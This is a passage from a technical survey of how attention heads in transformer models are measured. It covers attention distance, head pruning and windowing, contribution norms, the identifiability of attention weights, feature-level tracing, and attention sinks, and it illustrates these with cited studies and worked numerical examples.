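Whether attention distance rises with depth also depends on the model's design. Aggarwal trained causal models of 124 million to 757 million parameters in which the early layers had fewer, wider heads than usual. Compared with standard models of the same size, the early layers attended over shorter distances and the middle layers over longer ones. The new models also predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 3.360 instead of 3.375 at the smallest size. However, head width and attention distance changed together, so the experiment does not show that distance caused the gain.

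### How training changes the order of local and global heads in vision models

A convolutional network, the older standard for images, combines information from small neighbourhoods in its early layers and from larger areas in later ones, up to the whole image. A vision transformer can attend to the whole image from its first layer, so any preference for nearby patches has to come from training.

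Raghu and colleagues (2021) studied this by varying the amount of training data. According to Santiago Toledo and Martínez's summary of the results, models pretrained on about 300 million images had local heads in their lower layers, while large models trained on only 1.2 million images had uniformly long attention distances in those layers. A smaller model with coarser patches developed some local heads from the 1.2 million images, which suggests the amount of data matters relative to the size of the model.

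Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, instead varied the training task across six vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, and compared them using 5,000 images. Two models had learned from labels or captions, two from recognising altered views of the same image, and two from reconstructing hidden parts of an image. In the first four, every head in the last layers was global. The two reconstruction models kept a mixture of local and global heads there, and their average distances stayed lower. This is plausible, since filling in a missing patch requires local detail through the last layers.

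Raghu and colleagues reported that early layers mix local and global heads, while later layers have only global heads. Walmer and colleagues found mixtures in most layers, but the average attention distance in all six models started high, fell around layers 3 to 6 and then diverged by training method. Their fully supervised model therefore fits Raghu and colleagues' description in its last layers but not in its first.

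Walmer and colleagues also centred each attention map on its query and averaged the maps, which showed differences between local heads that attention distance does not measure. Some heads attended almost entirely to the query's own patch, some to a symmetrical neighbourhood around it, and others to a patch in one fixed direction, such as the one directly above. Heads that attend one patch up or one patch down have the same attention distance but supply different information about how features are arranged. Walmer and colleagues found heads with a fixed offset in all six models. They argue that vision transformers need these heads, but they inferred this from the heads' presence and did not test it by removing them.

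Long distances can be just as ambiguous. In the middle and late layers of the two models trained on labels or captions, many heads attended to the same few places across heads and layers, and these places had no apparent relation to the image. A distance score would class those heads as global, but their maps show little sign that they combine distant parts of the scene.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez kept the model and the amount of data fixed and changed how they prepared the training images. Their model was small, with 2.4 million parameters and 8 layers of 8 heads. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, no head had an attention distance below 0.316 when the images were simply cropped and flipped. With a modern procedure that used three additional techniques, one head had a distance of 0.008.

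To find the cause, they trained the model with all eight combinations of the three techniques. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, accounted for most of the difference. The minimum distance was at most 0.024 in the four runs with CutMix and at least 0.210 in the four without it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that having to classify an image from part of it pushes early layers towards local features. CutMix alone raised accuracy from 48.5 to 55.1 per cent, but a different technique, which alters colours and geometry, raised it to 55.2 per cent without producing such a local head.

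The size of the effect did not carry over to other datasets. With the same modern procedure, including CutMix, the minimum distance was 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the CIFAR-100 runs without CutMix. Each minimum comes from one head among 64 in a single training run, so repeated runs could change the ranking.

The most local head is also less like a convolution than its score suggests. On this grid, a distance of 0.008 is about 0.08 patches. Every other patch is at least one patch away, so the head must give more than 90 per cent of its patch weight to the query's own patch. It therefore moves hardly any information between patches.

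### Pruning heads by distance

If attention distance identifies the heads that bring in distant information, removing the heads with the longest distances should harm performance most when the evidence is far away. Jeon and Ham tested this on diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, with attention in both directions.

In one study, researchers generated 700 documents with three missing details about a client's project. The sentence naming the project came before the gap and the sentences giving the details came after it, with filler and misleading statements in between. The distance from the gap to the evidence ranged from about 5 to 300 tokens. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, became less accurate as this distance grew.

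Jeon and Ham then ranked the heads in each layer by attention distance. They called the top 25 per cent global and the bottom 25 per cent local, giving eight heads of each kind per layer. The ranking was very consistent between documents, with an average correlation of 0.94. But all 700 documents came from the same template, so this is little evidence of how the ranking would change between, say, a story and a computer program.

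Setting the output of the global heads to zero reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to the local heads, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further away. Two other diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, showed similar trends. The widening is important because a constant gap could be explained by global heads mattering more for every kind of prediction. It would be more convincing if measured in percentage points. Jeon and Ham plot relative changes in accuracy, and if they divided each loss by the unpruned accuracy, which falls with distance, an equal loss in percentage points would look larger for distant evidence. The experiment also did not include randomly chosen heads for comparison.

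Attention distance was not enough to show which of the global heads mattered, because they all had long attention distances for their layer. When Jeon and Ham removed the global heads from one layer at a time, the damage varied substantially between layers. They then strengthened the global heads in the most sensitive quarter of the layers by adding an extra 30 per cent of the part of each head's output that the local heads' outputs could not reproduce. This raised LLaDA-8B's score on Ruler, a set of tests on long texts, from 26.2 to 29.5. Strengthening the global heads in the least sensitive quarter of the layers instead reduced the score to 23.4.

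### Confining heads to a short window

A more practical test is to find which heads can do without distant tokens. Full attention needs more memory as a text grows, so engineers often restrict some heads to a sliding window of recent tokens. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing these heads in four Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used a window of 1,024 tokens and did not retrain the models before testing them.

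Two of the scores are computed directly from attention weights. One is the share of weight inside the window, which is 1 minus the non-local share defined above. The other is the distance from the last token of the answer, used as the query, back to the position with the largest weight. Heads often put their largest weight on the first token, and this score then counts them as long-range regardless of what information they get from it.

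Other scores also indicate what the attention is for. One uses a text made of a random block repeated four times and measures how strongly each head attends to the matching places in earlier copies, much like the repeated-phrase head in GPT-2. Another multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, squares the result and computes the share inside the window. Under this score, a head can place much of its weight outside the window and still count as local if small changes in those distant weights hardly affect the loss.

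Ghaddar and colleagues also developed a method, BOSCH, that does not use a locality score. It tries combinations of windowed heads and keeps those that preserve the model's accuracy on a sample task. The table averages their published results over the four models. In the needle tests, the model must find a particular item hidden in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. LongBench includes tasks such as question answering and summarising.

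| How the windowed heads were chosen | Needle tests, 50% windowed | Needle tests, 75% windowed | LongBench, 50% windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No windowed heads | 97.7 | 97.7 | 54.0 |
| Direct search (BOSCH) | 87.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| Loss-weighted share inside window | 85.2 | 57.9 | 34.0 |
| Attention to repeated text | 78.4 | 55.3 | 33.3 |
| Share of weight inside window | 66.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Distance of the largest weight | 55.6 | 12.0 | 33.1 |
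| Whole layers at random | 27.2 | 14.4 | 29.0 |

On the needle tests, the two scores based only on weights did clearly worse than the two that also used content or loss, and they were particularly unreliable in the smallest model. When half of that model's heads were windowed according to their share of weight, it scored 12.3, compared with 38.0 when whole layers were windowed at random. The three larger models scored between 81 and 87 with the same share-of-weight method. When only a quarter of the heads were windowed, choosing them by the distance of their largest weight kept the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models at 98 or above.

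On LongBench, however, the averages for the four locality scores in the table lie within two points of each other, so the advantage of the loss-weighted score seems largely specific to finding a hidden item. Ghaddar and colleagues computed that score on needle examples and used the same examples for their search, which may have favoured both methods on the needle tests. The search still led by about five points on LongBench, where it had no such advantage.

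Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed rankings to "entanglement", in which a head's role can change once other heads have lost access to distant tokens. Under a fixed ranking, every head limited to a window when 25 per cent of heads are restricted would also be limited at 50 per cent. In their search, between 26 and 30 per cent of the heads chosen at the lower level were not chosen at the higher one. That figure would be about 50 per cent if the two selections were unrelated, so the choices overlapped but did not follow a single order. Some of the difference could come from randomness in the search, which repeated runs at the same level would reveal.

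They also put the dropped heads back into the larger selection, replacing others picked at random. The needle score fell from 94.0 to 87.9 in the 14-billion model with half its heads windowed, and from 78.3 to 57.1 in the smallest model. The dropped heads were therefore worse choices than the ones they replaced, but entanglement may not be the reason, since almost any random change to an optimised selection could lower the score.

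A model that scores poorly right after the change may still be able to work without those distant connections. Information can travel beyond the window in several short steps across layers, and training can adapt the remaining heads. Ghaddar and colleagues windowed 75 per cent of the heads in several models, then trained the models on another 2.5 billion tokens. With heads chosen by the search or by the loss-weighted score, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models recovered nearly all of their original performance on the needle tests, although a gap remained on LongBench.

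## What a head transfers compared with its weights

Measures of contribution take account of the value vectors and the output matrix, which attention entropy and attention distance leave out.

### The output as a sum of contributions

Multiplication by the output matrix is linear, so one can apply it to each weighted value vector separately and add up the results. If $W$ is the head's part of the output matrix, then

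$$o_i W = \sum_j c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, v_j W.$$

The vector $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$, and $v_j W$ is the transformed value vector. In the worked example, the output matrix changed nothing, and position 1 had the largest weight but the shortest contribution. An output matrix that shrank the first coordinate to a hundredth of its size would cut the length of position 2's contribution from 0.4 to 0.004 and leave position 3's at 0.6. Therefore, neither the attention weight nor the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied reliably indicates the length of a position's contribution.

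Contributions with large norms can cancel each other. For example, a head might give weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to three positions whose transformed value vectors are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The first two contributions are (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0), which sum to zero, so the output, (0, 0.1), comes entirely from the position with a weight of 0.1.

If all the value vectors are equal, the attention weights don't affect the head's output. The weights sum to 1, so the output is that shared vector whether the head attends to one position or evenly to 100, although the entropy is 0 in the first case and 4.61 nats in the second. Adding the same vector to every value vector also adds that vector to the output, whatever the weights. The weights therefore affect the output only through the differences between value vectors.

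### Contribution lengths in BERT and in translation

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed using the length of each contribution, $\lVert c_{ij} \rVert$, in place of the weight. They called this norm-based analysis ("norm" is the mathematical term for length) and applied it to BERT using 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used.

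Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22 per cent of their mean. For ordinary words, the lengths were almost unrelated to the weights, with a rank correlation of −0.06. A weight is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much an ordinary word contributes. The correlation was −0.69 for separator tokens, the best-known case of large weight with little content, −0.34 for the start-of-text marker, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. The tokens that received the most attention tended to have short vectors, and their contributions were generally small.

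Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus seems to limit the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, and an attention map does not show vector length.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found a related pattern in the language model Llama 3.2-1B. They first estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by inserting it into 150 questions and measuring how far it moved the model's answers from their average. They then split the product of each head's value and output matrices into pairs of directions. Each pair consists of an input direction $r_m$, to which the head responds, and an output direction, in which it writes, with a strength $\omega_m$.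 For a residual-stream vector $h$, the length of the transformed vector is

$$\sqrt{\sum_m \omega_m^2\,(r_m \cdot h)^2}.$$

More informative words aligned more closely with each head's strongest input directions, so heads tend to write longer vectors from these words. Rarer words were generally more informative by this measure, which fits the pattern in BERT. However, the analysis used only the top three directions of each head, and a correlation across words does not show that the longer vectors affect the output.

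Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether contributions recover word alignments better than weights do. They trained a German-to-English transformer five times and matched each English word that the decoder had just read to a German word. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an average alignment error rate of 29.8, while choosing the one with the longest contribution gave 25.0. The improvement came mainly from the end-of-sentence token, which had large weights but short vectors. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

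The layer with the longest average contributions also had the best alignments, which suggested that contribution length could identify the best layer without reference data. But this rule failed when Kobayashi and colleagues matched German words to the English word about to be produced. The layer it selected had an alignment error rate of 83.0, compared with 41.4 for the best layer. The error rate also measures agreement with human alignments rather than what the network used. Ghader and Monz argued that translating a verb may require other words in the sentence. A method that recovers the alignment more accurately could therefore still leave out information the model needs.

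### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

BERT adds the heads' outputs to the vector already at the position and then normalises the sum, and the 2020 analysis covers neither step. The same researchers extended it to both in 2021. The extension relies on the fact that the sum still splits into separate terms:

$$x_i' = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i + \sum_h \sum_j c^{h}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and LN is layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The standard deviation depends on the whole sum, but after the model has run it is a known number. Treating it as fixed, one can apply the subtraction, division and multiplication to each term separately.

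The vector $x_i$ and the contributions of position $i$ to itself are then the part that the position retains, and all the other terms come from other positions. If the retained part has length 9 and the part from other positions has length 3, then 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent, comes from other positions. The share can be this low even when every head puts all its weight on other positions. The standard deviation divides both parts equally, so it cancels out of the ratio, but the learned factors can change the ratio by enlarging some coordinates more than others.

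Kobayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the vectors entering BERT's layers had an average length of 19.9. In one head of the second layer, the transformed value vectors averaged 4.0 and none was longer than 6.2. A head's output is a weighted average of these vectors, so this head could never add a vector longer than 6.2. Twelve heads could together add a much longer vector if their outputs pointed the same way. Still, a head that attends entirely to other positions may make only a fairly small change at the query's own position. These lengths don't show how such changes accumulate over many layers.

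### An entropy of contributions

Kobayashi and colleagues did not define an entropy for contributions, but one follows directly from their measure. Divide each length by the total for the query and apply Shannon's formula:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\lVert c_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert c_{im} \rVert}, \qquad H^{c}_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}.$$

This version discounts weight on positions with little content. In the earlier case, two separators share half the weight of a row and 126 ordinary tokens share the rest, so the attention entropy is 3.46 nats, or about 32 effective positions. If the separators' transformed vectors are a tenth as long as the others, they make up only 9 per cent of the contributions, and the contribution entropy is 4.76 nats, or about 117 effective positions.

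The entropy can also stay almost the same while the ranking of positions changes completely. In the worked example, the attention entropy is 1.09 nats and the contribution entropy is 1.11 nats, yet position 1 goes from the largest share to the smallest. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the output that each contribution supplies along the output's direction, calculated as $c_{ij} \cdot o_i / \lVert o_i \rVert^2$ with the identity as the output matrix.

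| Position | Attention weight | Share of contribution length | Share along the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Contribution entropy ignores direction, so twenty equal contributions count as twenty effective positions whether they point in the same direction or in twenty different ones. It also misses cancellation. In the earlier example with opposed vectors, two positions cancel and the third supplies the entire output, yet the two that cancel have 95 per cent of the contribution length. The shares along the output are more informative here, at 0, 0 and 1, but such shares can be negative in general, and Shannon's formula does not accept negative numbers.

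Lengths can also mislead because they include whatever the value vectors have in common. In BERT, every value vector contains the same learned bias. Because the weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the output however the head attends. Kobayashi and colleagues left out a different constant, which the model adds after combining the heads, because it has no bearing on the interaction between tokens. The same reasoning would justify removing the bias from the value vectors, but they kept it in the transformed vectors. Finally, a long contribution matters to the model's answer only if later layers use its direction.

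### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output does not determine its weights when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. Many sets of weights could then have produced the same output from the given value vectors, so the paper calls the weights non-identifiable.

Consider one query in a text of $n$ tokens. Its weights form a row $a$ of $n$ numbers, the transformed value vectors form a table $T$ with one row per token, and the head's output is $aT$. The argument has four steps:

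1. Each value vector has $d$ entries. However many tokens there are, at most $d$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent, and the remaining rows are combinations of these.
2. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output the same if $\delta T = 0$. This imposes at most $d$ independent conditions on the $n$ entries of $\delta$, so there are at least $n-d$ independent directions in which the weights can change.
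3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must sum to 0. One more condition leaves at least $n-d-1$ directions.
4. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a sufficiently small multiple of any $\delta$ is allowed.

BERT's heads have $d = 64$, so for a text of 128 tokens, a query's weights can change in at least $128 - 64 - 1 = 63$ independent ways without changing the head's output. For texts of 65 tokens or fewer, there may be no such changes.

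A head that attends to three positions with scalar values 0, 1 and 2 outputs 1 when its weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Fixing the output and the sum of the weights leaves $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ direction in which the weights can change, which is (1, −2, 1). The rows (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) therefore also give an output of 1, although they have one, two and three effective positions respectively. Softmax cannot produce the exact zeros in these rows, but it can get arbitrarily close.

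On long texts, attention weights with very different entropies can produce the same output. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with $d$ entries equals a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. Suppose a head with 64-entry value vectors attends evenly to 4,000 tokens, which gives an entropy of 8.29 nats. The head could produce exactly the same output by attending to at most 65 of those tokens, with an entropy of at most 4.17 nats.

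Brunner and colleagues concluded that explanations based on attention may be unwarranted when the weights are not identifiable. This conclusion needs qualifying, because two rows of weights that give the same output on one input can respond differently when the input changes. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, raising the middle value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 under the weights (0, 1, 0) but leaves it unchanged under (0.5, 0, 0.5). If the weights stay fixed, the weight on a position is the rate at which the head's output changes with that position's value vector. It therefore doesn't follow that the actual weights are irrelevant just because they cannot be recovered from one output.

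### Which alternative weights a head could produce

Requiring the weights to be non-negative does not make them unique, because the fourth step already meets this requirement, but it does limit how far they can change. When nearly all the weight is on one position, most changes would make some tiny weight negative, so the weights in such rows can usually change only slightly.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raised a more substantial objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The original argument leaves out the requirement that the alternative weights come from queries and keys. If the query and key vectors have 64 entries, the head's table of scores has a rank of at most 64, so at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. Many of the alternative attention maps would need scores with a higher rank.

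To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews and examined reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they randomly generated 1,000 alternative attention maps that left the output unchanged and whose weights were non-negative and summed to one. All of them required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. This shows that the head usually cannot produce a randomly chosen alternative, but it does not rule out that other alternatives are possible. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights can still be non-unique.

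Counting degrees of freedom suggests why both findings can be true. If the keys are fixed, a query with 64 entries has just enough freedom to match an output with 64 coordinates, so a small change to the query will generally change the output. If all the queries and keys in a 128-token text can vary, they supply 16,384 degrees of freedom. About 4,200 of these have no effect on the weights, and matching the outputs imposes 8,192 conditions, which leaves about 4,000. Different weights that give the same outputs therefore probably exist, but random sampling would almost never find them.

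Bhardwaj and colleagues also proposed lengthening the value vectors from 64 to 512 entries and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a trained model, this made the weights identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy on ten text-classification datasets was similar to or better than that of the standard design. But these tasks may require little of attention, since on the film reviews the standard model was 88.4 per cent accurate with single-entry keys and 80.3 per cent with the usual 64 entries.

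### Removing the part of the weights that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention to remove the part of a row that does not affect the output. They subtract the row's projection onto the directions $\delta$ that satisfy $\delta T = 0$, and the remainder is the effective attention. Rows that give the same output have the same effective attention.

In BERT, effective attention matched raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlated with it less as texts grew longer. Effective attention did not show raw attention's peak on separators in the middle layers, which agrees with the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured there. The two methods differ on short texts, where effective attention leaves raw attention unchanged but Kobayashi and colleagues' method still accounts for the length of each value vector.

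The entries of effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they cannot be read as shares. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, every attention row that gives an output of 1 has an effective attention of (0, 0.2, 0.4). These entries sum to 0.6, and the largest is on the third position even when all the attention weight is on the second. Shannon entropy and attention distance therefore cannot be applied to effective attention without further assumptions.

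Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to solve this by subtracting only changes that also keep the sum of the weights the same. The result, which they call efficient attention, always sums to 1. They also claim to prove that it is never negative, but it can be. With values of 1, −1 and 0 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is approximately (0.82, −0.15, 0.33). Efficient attention may be useful for deciding whether two rows are equivalent, but it is not in general a probability distribution, so its entropy cannot always be computed.

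### Why a head attends and what it carries

Contribution lengths measure how much a head moves from a position, but not what that content means or why the head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied both questions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the vector space, often with a recognisable meaning such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

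A head's score before softmax is a product of two linear functions, one of the vector at the query and one of the vector at the key. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits exactly into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

$$s = \sum_{f,g} z_f\, y_g\, \big(u_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_g\big) + \text{remaining terms},$$

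where $z_f$ and $y_g$ are the strengths of the features at the query and the key, $u_f$ and $u_g$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Large terms indicate which combination of features raised the score.

Kamath and colleagues compute how much of the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another passes through each head. This "head loading" multiplies the attention weight by the extent to which the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature. It measures the head's contribution along one meaningful direction, whereas contribution length ignores direction.

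In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions Aunt Sally and must complete a later sentence that breaks off after "Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" forward gave that token a high attention score partly because of its "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. Kamath and colleagues reduced this feature only where it entered the attention scores of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for aunts. When they also froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

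Another example shows that where heads attend can itself carry information. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used a group of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together. When the question said "red", a different group attended to "banana". Which group attended there explained the difference between the answers, whereas the features at "banana" did not clearly do so. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved their attention and changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

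The method explains attention scores better than attention weights because softmax makes positions compete. Fully explaining a weight also requires explaining why other positions scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for those inhibiting effects by hand. Reconstruction errors can also hide part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but errors obscured how the model had identified the correct answer. They also left open how word order affects the repetition of a name.

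### How content spreads over several heads

A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature in the substitute could move through a weighted combination of heads. A version that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread features over several heads, but call the work preliminary. If they are right, the entropy of one head may describe only part of a single transfer.

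Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found a similar spread when they measured effects on the output. They asked ten models to name the main object in an image. To block a head's transfer from image to text, they replaced the image's keys and values in that head with averages. When they blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80 per cent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect on the answer's score.

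Kim and colleagues therefore blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's score from which heads remain intact. Each head's coefficient estimates how much that head contributes. On average, the linear model explained more than 77 per cent of the variance for every vision-language model, so adding up the heads' separate effects approximates the score well. Some of the remaining variance may come from heads acting in combination.

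These coefficients showed no significant correlation with the weight that heads gave the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. Weights were more useful for comparing parts of the image. When Kim and colleagues blocked sets of image tokens instead, the tokens' estimated contributions correlated with their attention weights (0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), although many tokens with large weights contributed little.

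The models also had redundant routes, since reducing the answer's score below 20 per cent of its normal level required removing many more heads than were needed to restore it above 80 per cent. The gap was wider in larger models. These results come from one simple task and only from images that the models had identified correctly, so the models might distribute the work differently for questions that require reasoning about several objects.

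## Attention sinks and how they distort both measures

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the attention weight while contributing little content. It is often the first token of a text or a marker between passages. In many language models, a sink receives more weight than all other tokens combined, so attention entropy and attention distance depend mostly on the sink's share.

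### Separators in BERT and the first token in GPT-2

In BERT's middle layers, more than half of the attention goes to separators, which occur only twice in a segment. Clark and colleagues point out that if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the separators would get about 1/64 of the weight. Early heads often attended to the marker at the start of the text, middle heads to separators, and deep heads to full stops and commas.

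One explanation is that separators collect information about a passage for other heads to use. Clark and colleagues doubted this, because a position that collects information should attend broadly, and the separators gave more than 90 per cent of their weight to themselves and each other. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because separators have short transformed value vectors. If those of ordinary words were ten times as long, 10 per cent of the weight would supply about half of the contribution length.

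Clark and colleagues preferred to interpret attention to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to something, but that can be a position that adds little to its output. In one head in the eighth layer, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs 87 per cent of the time, while words other than nouns, which had no such verb, mostly attended to a separator.

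Clark and colleagues also computed how much BERT's training loss would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, these gradients were very small for separators, which supports the view that the separators' content hardly matters. However, the calculation changes one weight at a time, whereas in the model any weight taken off a separator has to go to other tokens. The gradients for those tokens may be large, so moving weight off the separator could still change the loss a lot.

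In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57 per cent of the attention weight on average, and some heads gave it more than 97 per cent. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" because other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when there was nothing relevant to attend to. Heads in the initial layers gave the first token little weight.

### How a sink changes entropy and distance

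Suppose a query at position 1,001 gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to the token just before it. Its attention distance is $0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1 = 900.1$ tokens, and its entropy is 0.33 nats. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weight to sum to 1 reduces the distance to 1 token and the entropy to 0. Whether the head appears to be one of the most far-reaching in the model or one of the most local therefore depends on whether the first token is included.

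More generally, let $s$ be the share of weight on the first token, and let $H'$ and $D'$ be the entropy and distance of the other weights after rescaling. Then

$$H_i = h(s) + (1-s)\,H', \qquad D_i = s\,(i-1) + (1-s)\,D',$$

where $h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. With $s = 0.9$ at position 1,001, the entropy must lie between 0.33 and 1.02 nats and the distance between 900 and 1,000 tokens, whatever the head does with the rest of its weight. Without a sink, the ranges would be 0 to 6.91 nats and 0 to 1,000 tokens.

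| Weights of a query at position 1,001 | Entropy | Distance | Entropy without first token | Distance without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on first token, 0.1 on previous token | 0.33 | 900.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 on first token, 0.1 evenly over the other 1,000 | 1.02 | 950.0 | 6.91 | 499.5 |
| All on previous token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A sink usually lowers entropy, but not always. A sink that takes half the weight raises entropy if the remaining weight covers fewer than four effective positions and lowers it if it covers more. Sinks more consistently raise average distance, because the first token is the farthest one available to a causal query. A head that gave 90 per cent of its weight to the first token and the rest to the query's own position would have an average distance of about $0.45n$ over a text of $n$ tokens, compared with $0.25n$ for even attention. A head that moves almost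 no information can therefore have a higher average distance than one that averages the whole text.

### Corrections and what they hide

For their entropy scores, Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token, rescaled the other weights and dropped every query that gave the first token more than 90 per cent of its attention. Dropping these queries stops tiny leftover weights from counting as much as full rows, but it also makes the result depend on the cut-off. The first row of the table would just be kept, while the same row with 0.91 on the first token would be dropped.

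Excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights hides how little a head is doing. After the correction, the first and third rows of the table are identical, although the head in the third row gives ten times as much weight to the previous token. Dropping queries has a similar drawback. If a head is active for only 5 per cent of tokens, the corrected average omits the 95 per cent for which the head was idle.

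Contribution entropy needs neither a cut-off nor a list of sinks, because it already discounts positions with short value vectors. But converting contribution lengths into shares also discards their total. If the sink contributes nothing, the first and third rows both have a contribution entropy of 0, even though the vector written in the first row is a tenth as long as the one in the third. Researchers can avoid this loss by reporting the total length too. If they use only the weights, they can report $s$ beside the corrected entropy and distance without losing information, because the two formulas above recover the raw values for each row.

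Excluding the first token works only if the sink is there. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies further sinks in certain language models, spread over several tokens and different in character from the first-token sink. Correcting for sinks is even harder in diffusion language models. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks move and often fall on mask tokens or white space. The paper replaces the moving sink with a dedicated token in a stable position, which improved performance and would also let researchers know which token to exclude. In models that process images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) describes sinks on image patches that carry little information, some inherited from the image encoder and others formed in the language model.

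### Why sinks form

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text with a fixed amount of memory. A sliding window allows this by storing keys and values only for the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the identity of the original tokens hardly mattered.

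They attribute this to the first tokens supplying much of the denominator in softmax. If a token with 0.9 of the weight disappears, every other weight becomes ten times as large. Excluding a sink and rescaling the row has the same effect. The corrected row fairly describes how a head divides its remaining weight, but a model that used such rows could fail badly. The severity varied between models. For Falcon-7B, with a memory of 2,048 tokens, perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

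Xiao and colleagues suggest that early tokens become sinks because nearly all later tokens can attend to them. To test whether one sink token is enough, they trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch. A model trained with an extra learnable token at the start of every sample reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept that token and the latest 1,023. The ordinary model reached 18.49 when it kept one initial token and 18.05 when it kept two.

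Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained many small models to see what produces a sink. In their standard setup, a model with about 60 million parameters, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They measured it by the sink rate, the percentage of heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds 0.3.

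The sink rate has to be measured at a fixed text length. In a causal model, a head that attends evenly gives the first token an average weight of 0.07 over 64 tokens, the length Gu and colleagues used, but 0.34 over 8 tokens, which would count as a sink. The rate also averages over queries, so a head with an average of 0.4 may give the first token 40 per cent of its attention for every query, or all of it for some queries and none for others.

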